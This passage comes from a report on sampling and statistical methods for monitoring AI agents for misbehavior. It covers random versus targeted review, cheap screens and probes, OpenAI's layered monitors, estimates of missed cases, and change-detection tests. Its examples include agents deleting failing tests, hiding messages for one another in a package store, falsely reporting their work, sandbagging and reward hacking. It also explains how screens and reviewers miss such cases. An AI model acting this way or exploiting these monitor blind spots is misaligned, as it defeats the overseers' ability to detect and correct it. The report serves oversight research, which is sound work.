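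Combining strata with scores doesn't always work better than using the scores alone. With 2,500 labels from the proprietary data, the two methods did about equally well, given the uncertainty in both figures. On another set of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, the combination improved on random sampling by a factor of 2.20, while the scores alone improved on it by a factor of 3.44. Fixing each stratum's share of the labels can leave some strata with fewer labels than they would get from good scores alone. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also show mathematically that stratifying can't prevent a poor estimate when the scores within the strata are bad enough.

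The classifiers in these tests made mistakes on 0.44% to 19% of items, so even the lowest error rate was more than 20 times the rate of misbehavior in the example with 200 cases. The tests also measured how accurate an estimate was, not how soon someone found a new kind of error. Still, fixing each stratum's share has little downside and ensures that a badly scored group gets some attention. Raising the lowest scores within each stratum would also help with first detection, because no trajectory would then be almost impossible to select.

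### Random and targeted tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs its random and targeted audits as separate programs. The random program covers a stratified sample of about 15,000 returns a year, which auditors examine almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people underpay, to identify new kinds of noncompliance and to build a scoring system that helps choose returns for the targeted audits. The targeted audits aim to recover money, and the IRS doesn't use them to estimate underpaid income tax or to build the scores.

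This arrangement protects the estimate, but it is expensive, and critics object to the burden that random audits place on honest taxpayers. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) looks for a way to use the same audits for both purposes.

Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a model that predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would reveal. The method can automatically select a few returns with the highest predictions. It then stretches or compresses the differences between the remaining predictions, depending on how strongly the agency wants to favor high ones. It groups returns with similar adjusted values into strata, then repeatedly draws a stratum, favoring those with higher average values, and picks a return from it at random. Because every return has a known chance of selection, analysts can weight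 the results to get an unbiased estimate. The agency can also set a minimum chance for each stratum to make the estimate less variable.

The researchers tested the method on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, an algorithm could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and learned the results only after a delay. The table shows four of the strategies. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the estimate's percentage error over repeated trials.

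| Strategy | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the population estimate | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus about 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

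Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits and gave a nearly unbiased estimate. That estimate was less stable, with a spread about 1.7 times that of random audits. The differences in revenue among the three targeted strategies were within the margin of uncertainty. The two strategies that relied on the highest predictions used a model to fill in values for the returns nobody had audited. Their estimates were steadier but biased.

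Auditing only the highest predictions worked surprisingly well. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the predictions were noisy and the returns changed from year to year, so the strategy explored many kinds of return by accident. They warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. Relying on such accidents would be even riskier when looking for new agent misbehavior. Revenue also measures a different kind of success. A tax agency gains from each underpaid return it finds, even the thousandth of a familiar kind, whereas an organization looking for a new misbehavior needs one example of something that may be absent from the data behind its scores.

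### How many reviews to keep random

These results support reserving a fixed share of reviews for trajectories drawn at random from everything the agents did. Random reviews find fewer cases on average than well-targeted ones, but they can catch misbehavior that starts where the organization didn't expect it.

In the running example, suppose the organization spreads some of its 2,000 reviews at random across all trajectories and puts the rest in A. The table gives the mean number of cases a day at first detection.

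| Random share | 70% of cases are in A | No cases are in A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | Never found |
| 5% | 26 | 4,340 |
| 20% | 29 | 1,090 |
| 50% | 39 | 440 |
| 100% | 227 | 227 |

If the organization is right about A, a random share of 20% raises the average from 25 to 29 cases a day, which is about nine hours of growth. If it is wrong, the random reviews find an outbreak that reviewers would otherwise miss. A share of 5% barely raises the average, but it finds such an outbreak only once the outbreak affects 0.4% of all activity. Each time the organization doubles the share, it finds the outbreak about two days sooner.

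Mixing random and targeted samples may not improve on purely random sampling. *You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026) compared ways of measuring security problems on 500,000 websites. Estimates based only on the most popular sites can differ from the full list's values by up to 10.6 percentage points, and adding more top sites didn't remove the bias. Random samples gave accurate estimates. Combining the most popular sites with a random sample of the others was no better than random sampling alone, because much of the random part went toward correcting the bias from the top sites.

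For an organization that only wants an estimate, this is a good reason to sample entirely at random or with known weights. But the websites study didn't measure how quickly each method would find something new, which is the reason for targeting. An organization that also targets reviews can avoid the bias by estimating prevalence from the random reviews alone, or by weighting each trajectory based on its total chance of selection through either route. Zhang and colleagues also found that even random samples from the list of popular sites could differ by up to 19.6 percentage points from the rate on a much broader collection of websites. Random reviews likewise can't detect misbehavior in agents that nobody logs.

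The random reviews also give the organization a record that remains comparable when it changes its strata or scores. They provide examples for improving the scores, as the IRS's random audits do, because training a score only on targeted reviews leaves out the activity it leads reviewers to ignore. The next section uses random checks of unflagged traffic to estimate how much a screen misses.

The right share depends on how far the organization trusts its idea of where trouble starts. In the example, 20% seems a reasonable starting point, with more after a new model or tool makes past experience less relevant. Small groups need separate protection, because 400 random reviews a day would include one from a deployment with 500 daily trajectories only about once every five days. If that deployment could do serious harm, the organization should guarantee it a minimum number of reviews.

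## Cheap screens, and estimating what they miss

In a two-stage design, a screen that uses little compute scores every trajectory, and reviewers read the ones it flags plus a random share of the rest. Suppose the screen in the running example flags the 1,500 highest-scoring trajectories each day. That leaves 500 full reviews for a random sample of the other 998,500.

A screen can be quite poor and still help. It flags 0.15% of all trajectories, so it does better than chance if it catches more than 0.15% of the cases of misbehavior. The table shows how soon reviewers find the growing misbehavior with screens of different quality.

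| Design | Chance of finding a case on the first day | Mean cases a day at first detection |
|---|---|---|
| No screen, 2,000 random reviews | 1.6% | 227 |
| Screen flags 50% of cases | 99% | 11 |
| Screen flags 10% of cases | 57% | 14 |
| Screen flags 1% of cases | 8% | 51 |
| Screen flags no cases | 0.4% | 875 |

These figures assume that the screen is equally likely to flag every case. Real screens may instead flag nearly every case of the kinds of misbehavior their developers expected and almost none of the others. With such a screen, reviewers find an expected kind on the first day instead of after about 8 days, but typically need 12 days to find an unexpected one. Because late discoveries involve so many cases, the screen would have to recognize about three in four kinds to lower the average number of cases a day at first detection.

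### Screens that look inside the model

A screen can be a small classifier that reads the log, or it can use the agent's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. An activation probe is a small formula that checks those numbers for a particular pattern. It needs little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task by cheating. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, started from simple artificial code examples and used a method called difference in means. This method averages the activations for two sets of examples, such as cheating and honest work, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a probe can score new text by how far its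 activations point that way.

The researchers checked whether the direction reflected some accidental feature of the code examples by looking for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. The probes also caught reward hacking that language models missed when monitoring the agents' written reasoning.

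Goodfire considers it too slow and expensive to have a second language model judge everything. It points out that a recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts. Fully reviewing that many at $3 each would cost more than $1.4 billion.

But the researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. In the running example, only 0.001% of trajectories are cases on the first day, and the screen can flag no more than 0.15% of all activity. A probe that works well when half of all runs are cases may catch far fewer cases when the threshold is this strict. Probes also need access to the model's activations, which a company usually doesn't have if it rents a model from another firm.

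### OpenAI's layers

In March 2026, OpenAI relied on a single model to review its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking went through sessions after they ended, examined both the tool use and the reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. By late October, the company had put a cheaper check in front. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, numbered from 0 to 3, followed by a human response:

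- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which check every token.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, which can judge a suspicious passage in context in a way that a probe can't.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent. An agent can look for further evidence as well as read what it receives.
- Layer 3 is a further automated investigation.
- People then decide what to do.

Each layer reduces the amount of material for the next, more expensive one, but it can also miss cases of misbehavior. If each of the four automated layers passes on 90% of the cases that reach it, only 66% reach people. The loss is smaller if the layers tend to miss the same cases, because a case that one layer passes on is then more likely to be passed on by the others.

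OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past the monitors), and audits of current internal traffic. Incidents and simulations can show that a layer misses a kind of misbehavior that someone already knows about or has invented. To find out what the layer is missing now, someone has to read traffic it has cleared.

### Estimating misses from a random sample

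The flagged trajectories show how often the screen's flags are right, but not how many cases it misses. User complaints can't fill that gap, since Dobi and colleagues found at Pinterest that the prevalence of rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. In live traffic, the only direct evidence of misses comes from reading trajectories that the screen passed. If reviewers choose these at random, they can also estimate the total number of cases.

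In the example, reviewers read 500 of the 998,500 unflagged trajectories, so each one they read represents about 2,000. If they find one case, the best estimate is that the screen missed about 2,000 cases that day. That estimate is very uncertain, because finding one case is reasonably compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 cases per sample. If the average were 0.025, reviewers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding one or more cases, and if it were 5.6, they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding one or fewer. Multiplying both averages by 2,000 gives a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 11,000 missed cases.

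If reviewers find no cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, which is about 6,000 missed cases a day. These figures hold only if reviewers recognize every case they read. If they recognize 80%, the estimate from finding one case rises to about 2,500 misses a day, and the upper limit from finding none rises to about 7,500.

Suppose reviewers also confirm 30 cases among the flagged trajectories. With one case in the random sample, the screen would appear to have flagged 30 of about 2,030 cases, a sensitivity of 1.5%. But given the interval for the misses, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.3% to 37%. The organization knows the screen misses some cases, but can't tell from one day's sample whether it needs minor repairs or a replacement.

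If conditions are steady, the limit falls from 6,000 to about 200 missed cases a day after 30 clean days. But for misbehavior that doubles every two days, old samples count for so little that the limit never falls below about 1,800.

A much larger sample would give a useful answer in one day. If reviewers read a random 5% of a million unflagged trajectories, each trajectory they read would represent only 20 in the full set. If they found no misbehavior, they could estimate that at most about 60 cases a day were being missed, again assuming perfect reviewers. That would take 50,000 readings, or 25 times the organization's daily budget for full reviews. A layered system could have a cheaper model do the reading instead.

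Suppose a cheap model reads the 5% sample, catches 40% of the cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 500 false flags, so the 500 full reviews that would have gone to random trajectories can go to the flagged ones instead. If the cheap model and the full review make independent mistakes, together they catch 32% of the cases in the sample. A day without a confirmed case then limits the misses to about 190, compared with 7,500 if the 500 reviews go to random trajectories. If the screen is blind to a growing misbehavior, this arrangement finds it at an average of about 32 cases a day instead of 875. If each of the 50,000 cheap readings costs a hundredth as much as a full review, they add 25% to the budget.

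Independence is a strong assumption because readers that use similar evidence tend to miss similar things. If a screen and a reviewer both read an agent's reasoning, a convincing false account of its work may mislead both. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used to read transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. At least some of the random sample should therefore go to a different kind of reader, such as a person or a model from another developer.

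Sampling what each layer clears separately can also help. Suppose probes pass 20,000 trajectories to a model reviewer, which clears 18,500 and sends 1,500 to full review. If the organization takes 100 of its 500 random reviews from the 18,500 and all 100 are clean, that limits the model reviewer's misses to about 560. If the other 400, taken from what the probes cleared, are also clean, that limits the probes' misses to about 7,400. The organization learns little more about the total number of misses, but much more about how well the model reviewer works.

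The same approach works for scores just below the screen's threshold. Reviewers could take 250 trajectories from the 10,000 with the next-highest scores, so that each represents only 40, and 250 from everything else. This split is good for learning whether the threshold is too strict, but worse for discovering a kind of misbehavior the screen can't detect, because finding no misses in the sample from the rest would still be consistent with almost 12,000 misses there, instead of 6,000.

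### Learning only from what the screen flags

Developers often improve a screen by training it on reviewers' decisions. If reviewers read only the trajectories that the old screen flagged, the training data leave out the misbehavior it missed, and the new screen may miss the same kinds of misbehavior.

Banks have this problem with card fraud. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) studied a stream of more than 75 million transactions over three years. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, usually by contacting the cardholder, and they quickly learn whether those transactions were fraudulent. For the rest, the bank has to wait to see whether a customer disputes the charge. The labels that arrive quickly are therefore few, and they are unrepresentative because the fraud detector determines which transactions are checked.

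The researchers trained one classifier on the labels that investigators supplied quickly and another on the labels that arrived later, then combined the two scores. This gave more accurate alerts than a single classifier trained on all the labels. In one large training set, the investigators' labels would have had little influence.

Banks eventually learn about much of the fraud their detectors missed, because cardholders read their statements and complain. Monitoring agents is harder in this respect, because nobody may ever complain about an agent that quietly switched off a safety check, and an unread trajectory can remain unlabeled forever.

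Suppose two kinds of misbehavior each occur in 200 trajectories a day. In one, agents delete tests they can't pass, and the screen flags half of these cases. In the other, agents leave messages for one another in a package store, and the screen flags one case in 1,000. If reviewers recognize 80% of the flagged cases, they find 80 deletions a day but only one message case about every six days. If developers then label unflagged trajectories as free of misbehavior, they train the next screen on almost 200 mislabeled message cases a day. The new screen may get better at catching deletions and even worse at catching messages.

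Testing the screen on the same data would make it appear to catch 100% of cases, because every known case would be one it had flagged.

Random reviews of unflagged trajectories reduce this bias, though slowly. With 500 reviews a day, reviewers would find a message case about once every 12 days. When developers estimate misses, they should count each one as about 2,000 trajectories. They can give it the same weight in training, but a few heavily weighted examples can make a classifier erratic. Developers might therefore look for similar cases first.

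OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is a method for choosing what to examine in safety evaluations. OpenAI describes it as combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and a logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a probability. Judging by its name, LASER seems to run in a loop in which a reasoning model labels some texts, a classifier learns from the labels, and the classifier's scores determine which texts the reasoning model reads next. This could gather many examples of a known problem at low cost. But unless each round included some random texts, the loop could keep returning to the kinds of problem it had already found.

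### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

Reviewers' mistakes also distort estimates, and when misbehavior is rare, false flags distort them most. The five or so false flags in a random sample of 500 would add about 10,000 to the estimated number of missed cases.

A standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen formula, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Let p be the true prevalence, Se the reviewer's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The share of trajectories that the reviewer flags is on average

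q = p × Se + (1 − p) × f.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (Se − f).

In the earlier example with 36 flags in 2,000 random reviews, q is 1.8% and the formula gives a prevalence of about 1%.

When prevalence is well below the false-positive rate, almost every flag is false and the formula's estimates are too noisy to use. If there are 200 cases a day, a random sample of 2,000 produces an average of 20.3 flags, of which only 0.3 are correct. Chance typically moves the total up or down by four or five. On a day with 14 flags, the formula gives −3,800 cases, and on a day with 27 it gives about 4,400. The standard error is about 2,800 cases, or 14 times the true number. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would make the average estimate much too high.

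Enlarging the sample is impractical. To bring the standard error down to 100 cases, the organization would need about 1.6 million reviews, more than the number of trajectories. It would also need to know the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the true rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the formula would overestimate the count by about 1,300 cases a day, however many trajectories reviewers read. Measuring the rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take about a million trajectories known to contain no misbehavior.

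Reading each flag a second time helps much more. If the second reader has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, the combined false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.01% and the sensitivity from 80% to 64%. The standard error for 2,000 reviews then falls from 2,800 cases to about 530, which is still larger than the true number of cases. The main obstacle is now the small number of cases in the sample.

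The sensitivity in the formula has to match the misbehavior and the kind of trajectory. Hall and Thompson measured 80% sensitivity for sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do, but the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking. An unfamiliar misbehavior may be even harder to catch than sandbagging. Cases that got past a screen are also likely to be subtler than those it flagged. If reviewers catch 80% of flagged cases but only 40% of unflagged ones, each case they find in the random sample represents about 5,000 misses, rather than the 2,500 implied by 80% sensitivity.

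A reviewer may also refuse. Hall and Thompson tried to use two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to assess the logs. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have helped, but they wanted to stay close to the one in METR's original study. If a monitoring system recorded such refusals as clean reviews, it would overstate the size of its sample. The error would be worse if the reviewer refused mainly when a trajectory contained something alarming, such as an attack on another company.

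Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating both error rates on a validation set from the same period and including their uncertainty in the final margin of error. In practice, Pinterest usually leaves its main figure uncorrected and watches the error rates for changes, partly by retesting the AI model on expert-labeled examples. This can work for tracking a common violation, where a steady error matters less than a change. But for a misbehavior that occurs in 0.02% of trajectories, an uncorrected figure would come almost entirely from false flags.

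### Reviewing many trajectories at once

*The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) proposed a way to screen US military draftees with fewer blood tests. A laboratory mixes samples from several men and tests the mixture for syphilis. A negative result clears all of them with one test. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately.

With k men in a group and a prevalence of p, a group tests positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average number of tests per man is therefore

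1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At a prevalence of 1%, groups of 11 need only about 0.2 tests per man, 80% fewer than testing each man separately. The reduction grows as the disease gets rarer. At 0.02%, the best group size is about 71, and each test covers 35 men on average.

If this worked equally well for agents, 2,000 reviews could cover about 71,000 trajectories. But testing mixed blood takes no more work than testing one sample, whereas reading 71 trajectories takes about 71 times as much work as reading one. To save work, the organization has to shorten the trajectories first, for example by having a cheap model summarize each one. Reviewers then read a batch of summaries and go back to the full trajectories if something looks wrong.

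Summaries can hide misbehavior, much as mixing blood samples can dilute an infected one until the test misses it. A summary of 50 actions may leave out the one that mattered, or repeat the agent's false statement that it converted all the tests. Even if a summary includes the clue, a reviewer reading 20 summaries may overlook it.

The table counts reading 20 summaries as one full review. When reviewers flag a batch, they fully review all 20 trajectories, and those reviews also count toward the 2,000. The table doesn't include the resources needed to make the summaries.

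| Chance that reviewers flag a batch with one case | Share of innocent batches they flag | Trajectories covered a day | Mean cases a day at first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No batches, full reviews only | – | 2,000 | 227 |
| 30% | 1% | 33,000 | 53 |
| 10% | 1% | 33,000 | 140 |
| 10% | 5% | 20,000 | 227 |
| 10% | 18% | 8,600 | 510 |

Reviewers can miss nine in ten cases at the batch stage and still find the misbehavior earlier than with full reviews alone, provided they rarely flag innocent batches. That is hard to do, because if each innocent summary has a 1% chance of looking suspicious, 18% of innocent batches will contain at least one that does, and following up on those batches will take most of the budget.

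Organizations can batch summaries at random to catch misbehavior that is visible in a single summary. If agents are coordinating, it is better to group related trajectories, such as those that wrote to the same folder, because a reviewer may notice a pattern that no single trajectory reveals. The summaries must keep details such as file locations and recipients for this to work. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one summary mentioning an odd folder in a package store might have seemed harmless, but 20 mentioning the same folder would have been hard to overlook.

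## Sequential tests for a change over time

When a behavior has a steady background rate, or reviewers can't tell real cases from false flags, the organization has to judge from daily counts whether misbehavior has increased.

Suppose reviewers read 2,000 random trajectories a day and wrongly flag an average of 20. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would treat 28 or more flags in a day as evidence of a rise, because chance alone produces that many on only about one day in 20. This is reasonable for a single test, but a team that repeats it every day has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks and a 99% chance within 100 days. Testing the running total instead of each day's count produces fewer false alarms, because most of the data stay the same from one day to the next. Even so, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37% after 100 daily tests, and it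 approaches 100% as testing continues.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common check for whether an AI judge that scores a language model's answers has drifted away from human ratings. The check compares the judge's scores with human ratings over a recent window and repeats the test after every new score. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Where a real change did occur, 16 of the 60 detections came before it.

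The simplest fix is a stricter daily limit. With a limit of 32 flags, chance would cause a false alarm about once every four months. Walter Shewhart proposed this kind of rule for factories in the 1920s. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) points out that the rule ignores everything before the latest observation and can be very slow to catch small changes. Five days with 27, 30, 29, 31 and 28 flags would raise no alarm, although chance is extremely unlikely to produce a total of 145 when 100 is normal.

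### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to add up evidence as it arrives. His sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares two hypotheses, such as a flag rate of 1% and a flag rate of 2%. After each review, the analyst updates a running total:

S_n = S_(n−1) + ln(f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n)),

where x_n is the latest result, f₀ is its probability at the old rate and f₁ its probability at the new one. A flag is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. A clean review is slightly less likely (98% instead of 99%), so it subtracts 0.0102.

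The analyst chooses the higher rate if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower rate if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the tolerated chance of wrongly choosing the higher rate, and β that of wrongly choosing the lower one. If both are 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. The test then needs about 680 reviews on average when the true rate is 2% and 850 when it is 1%. A fixed-size sample would need about 1,550 for the same error rates, because it can't stop early when the results are lopsided.

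This suits a question that needs one answer, such as whether a new model version draws more flags than the old one, but not open-ended monitoring. At a flag rate of 1%, the total falls by about 6.2 a day. An analyst who kept adding past the lower limit would have a total of about −187 after 30 quiet days. If the rate then doubled, the total would rise by 7.8 a day and take 24 days just to get back to zero.

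### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, removes this handicap by resetting the total whenever it would fall below zero:

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ln(f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n))).

The analyst raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. When nothing has changed, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least e^b steps. With daily updates, a threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6, is enough to limit false alarms to at most one per 100 days on average.

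The analyst updates W once a day by adding 0.703 times the number of flags and subtracting 20.3, which combines the contributions of all 2,000 reviews. The table shows this calculation for invented but typical counts from the running example.

| Days since the first cases | Cases that day | Flags in 2,000 reviews | Change | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,560 | 27 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 17 | 3,620 | 22 | −4.8 | 0 |
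| 18 | 5,120 | 30 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 19 | 7,240 | 33 | +2.9 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10,240 | 35 | +4.3 | 8.0 (alarm) |

W stays at zero after the first two changes because they would otherwise take it below zero. The results from the 18th to the 20th are decisive together, though no single day is. Still, by the time the alarm comes, 1% of all activity is misbehavior. With the same 2,000 reviews, reviewers typically flag their first real case after about 8 days, but this helps only if someone can then tell it from the false flags.

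The Shiryaev–Roberts rule treats the unknown start date differently. CUSUM uses the start date that fits the data best, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible start date:

R_n = (1 + R_(n−1)) × f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n).

If nothing has changed, the ratio f₁/f₀ averages 1, so R grows by an average of 1 per day. A threshold of 100 therefore gives an average run length of at least 100 days. With the counts in the table, R is about 2 on day 18, 59 on day 19 and 4,500 on day 20, so the alarm comes on the same day, day 20.

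Halme and Koivunen compared CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts in a simulation, with thresholds that gave both the same average run length. CUSUM had the shorter delay in the worst case, when the change came at the start of monitoring. Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when the change came later. An organization that expects to monitor for a long time before a change occurs might therefore prefer Shiryaev–Roberts, though the choice matters much less than the quality of the flags.

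### The price of fewer false alarms

After a change, W rises by a predictable average amount per review. This amount, I, is the information in one observation, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For flags it is

I = f₁ ln(f₁/f₀) + (1 − f₁) ln((1 − f₁)/(1 − f₀)),

where f₀ and f₁ are now the old and new flag rates. Since W has to climb to the logarithm of the average run length, the delay is about

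ln(average run length) / I.

No rule with the same average run length can do much better, at least when false alarms are very rare.

The run length and the delay must be in the same units. If the team updates W after every review, a run length of 100 days is 200,000 steps, and the threshold is 12.2. When the flag rate rises from 1% to 2%, I is 0.0039, so the delay is about 3,100 reviews, or 1.6 days. Making false alarms ten times as rare would add about 590 reviews, or seven hours, to the delay.

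A small rise is much harder to find, because information falls with the square of the size of the change. At about 250 cases a day, the flag rate is 1.02%, I is about 0.000002, and the formula gives six million reviews, or more than eight years. Counts of unconfirmed flags therefore can't reveal the early stage of a new misbehavior. Even at 20,000 reviews a day, detection would take ten months. Removing false flags helps far more than enlarging the sample. With the independent second reading described in the previous section, detecting 250 cases a day takes about 70 days.

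The eight-year figure is unreliable as a forecast because the formula is accurate only when the average time between false alarms is much longer than the delay it gives, and here that time is 100 days. A CUSUM tuned to this rise, with a threshold low enough to produce false alarms that often, would raise an alarm after about 60 days on average. It would do so after 100 days even if nothing had changed, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of a rise. If the team accepted only one false alarm in ten years, the delay would be about 16 months. The simple threshold is also cautious for larger changes. For a rise to 2%, a threshold set by simulation would roughly halve the delay.

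The formula can mislead in a different way when confirmed cases are few but nearly certain. Suppose the organization confirms flags so carefully that it wrongly confirms only one innocent trajectory in a million, or one every 500 days. If there are 200 cases a day and reviewers recognize 80% of those they read, the formula gives a delay of about nine days. But if the team raises an alarm at the first confirmed case, the delay is three days on average, with a false alarm still only every 500 days. The formula gives too long a delay because it assumes that evidence builds up in many small steps, when a single confirmed case supplies most of it.

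### When the change keeps growing

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the delay formula to changes that grow after they begin, such as a new wave of infections. The minimum delay is about the time it takes for the information from each day since the change to add up to the logarithm of the average run length.

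In the running example, the number of extra flags doubles every two days. The information they carry is roughly proportional to their square, so it doubles every day. With daily updates and one false alarm per 100 days, the sum reaches 4.6 after about 19 days, when there are about 7,000 cases a day. This is close to the result in the table and far sooner than eight years, because the rise is large by then. Reducing false alarms to one per 1,000 days would delay the alarm by just over half a day.

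Nobody knows the growth rate of a new misbehavior in advance, so Liang and colleagues also analyzed a version that estimates it from a window of recent data. The test in Liang and Veeravalli (2021), *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection*, assumes only that the average after the change stays above a chosen level. Both papers show how to use their tests to monitor a pandemic. The advantage of the second test for monitoring agents is that the team only has to decide what size of rise it cares about.

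### Poor's penalty for delay

Minimizing the average delay is the wrong goal if each day of delay does more damage than the one before. Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, replaced the length of the delay with a penalty that grows exponentially. For a delay of d steps, the penalty is

(β^d − 1) / (β − 1),

which equals 1 + β + β² and so on, up to β^(d−1). If β is the factor by which cases grow each day, this is the total number of cases up to the alarm divided by the number on the first day.

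In the running example, β is about 1.41. A rule that always takes 10 days to detect the change allows about 750 cases. A rule that takes 2 days half the time and 18 days the other half has the same average delay but allows an average of about 6,200 cases, more than eight times as many. An organization facing a spreading misbehavior should therefore care most about avoiding very late detections. *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (Beibel, 2000) suggests an exponential penalty for delay when losses grow exponentially after the change.

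The best rule under this penalty is a CUSUM with a constant added at every step:

W_n = max(0, W_(n−1)) + ln(f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n)) + ln β.

In the running example, ln β is 0.35 a day. This term makes a weak suspicion fade more slowly, and evidence just below the threshold can trigger an alarm a little sooner. The team therefore has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

The extra term makes little difference for a rise in flags from 1% to 2%, because an ordinary day lowers the total by 6.2. For a rise to 1.02%, an ordinary day lowers it by only 0.004, so the extra term would make W climb steadily whatever reviewers found, and the alarm would depend mainly on how many days had passed. Poor's rule can act sooner on good evidence, but it can't make up for weak data. It also assumes that only the penalty for delay grows, while each observation after the change remains equally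 informative.

### Tests that stay valid at any time

CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee depends on the analyst knowing how the data behave before the change. But the false-positive rate may vary with the agents' tasks, and the organization may stop or redirect its reviews after seeing the results. Anytime-valid tests are designed for these conditions.

They have a natural explanation in terms of betting. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the flag rate is at most 1%. Before each review, the bettor chooses a stake λ using only past results. Afterwards, the bettor's money is multiplied by

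1 + λ(x − 0.01),

where x is 1 for a flag and 0 for a clean review. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20, however often the bettor looks at the total. Statisticians call the sequence of totals an e-process. With a stake of about 1.01, a flag doubles the money and a clean review costs 1%, which are the same factors as in the test of 2% against 1%.

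*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this property for audits in which earlier results influence what the auditor tests next. An organization could likewise move reviews toward a suspicious group of agents without invalidating its test. But the hypothesis has to hold for every group. If 3% of innocent trajectories in the new group are falsely flagged, the bettor will make money even though no agent has misbehaved. *E-valuator* (2025) applies e-values, the building blocks of these tests, to models that check an agent's work.

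To detect a change that could start on any day, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new $1 bet at every step and add up the totals:

M_n = L_n × (M_(n−1) + 1),

where L_n is the factor by which the latest result multiplies each bet. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts formula with the likelihood ratio replaced by a bet. An alarm when M reaches 200,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 200,000 reviews, even if the results before the change depend on one another and their distribution varies. Shin and colleagues tried the method on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much for a standard model. It flagged the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, the first after its star player LeBron James returned.

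This flexibility can delay detection. If the false-positive rate varies between 0.8% and 1.2%, the hypothesis has to allow for 1.2%. A rise in flags from 1% to 2% then takes about 5,400 reviews to detect instead of 3,100. A rise from 1% to 1.02% will cause an alarm only by chance, because the hypothesis allows any rate up to 1.2%.

Not knowing the new rate adds a smaller delay. The analyst can run ten e-detectors, each tuned to a different rate, and average them. If one is well tuned, the average reaches the threshold by the time that detector reaches ten times the threshold. For a rise to 2%, this adds at most about 590 reviews. The delay grows with the number of unknowns. According to Halme and Koivunen, K unknown quantities add about (K/2) × ln(ln(average run length)) to the evidence required. With an average run length of 200,000 reviews, one unknown adds about 10%, and ten roughly double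 the total.

A team might want to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, rather than accept one every 100 days. Shin and colleagues show that this is possible, but the delay in detecting a change then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For permanent monitoring, a tolerable rate of false alarms is therefore usually the better target.

None of these tests can by itself distinguish a change in the agents from a change in the reviewer. Li addresses this by having the current AI judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have labeled. The agents can't affect those scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge changed. Using an anytime-valid test on the fixed set, Li detected a silent switch to another judge model in all 60 runs. A carefully calibrated version of an older method, the Page–Hinkley test, detected that switch only 8% of the time.

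### Many groups, few looks

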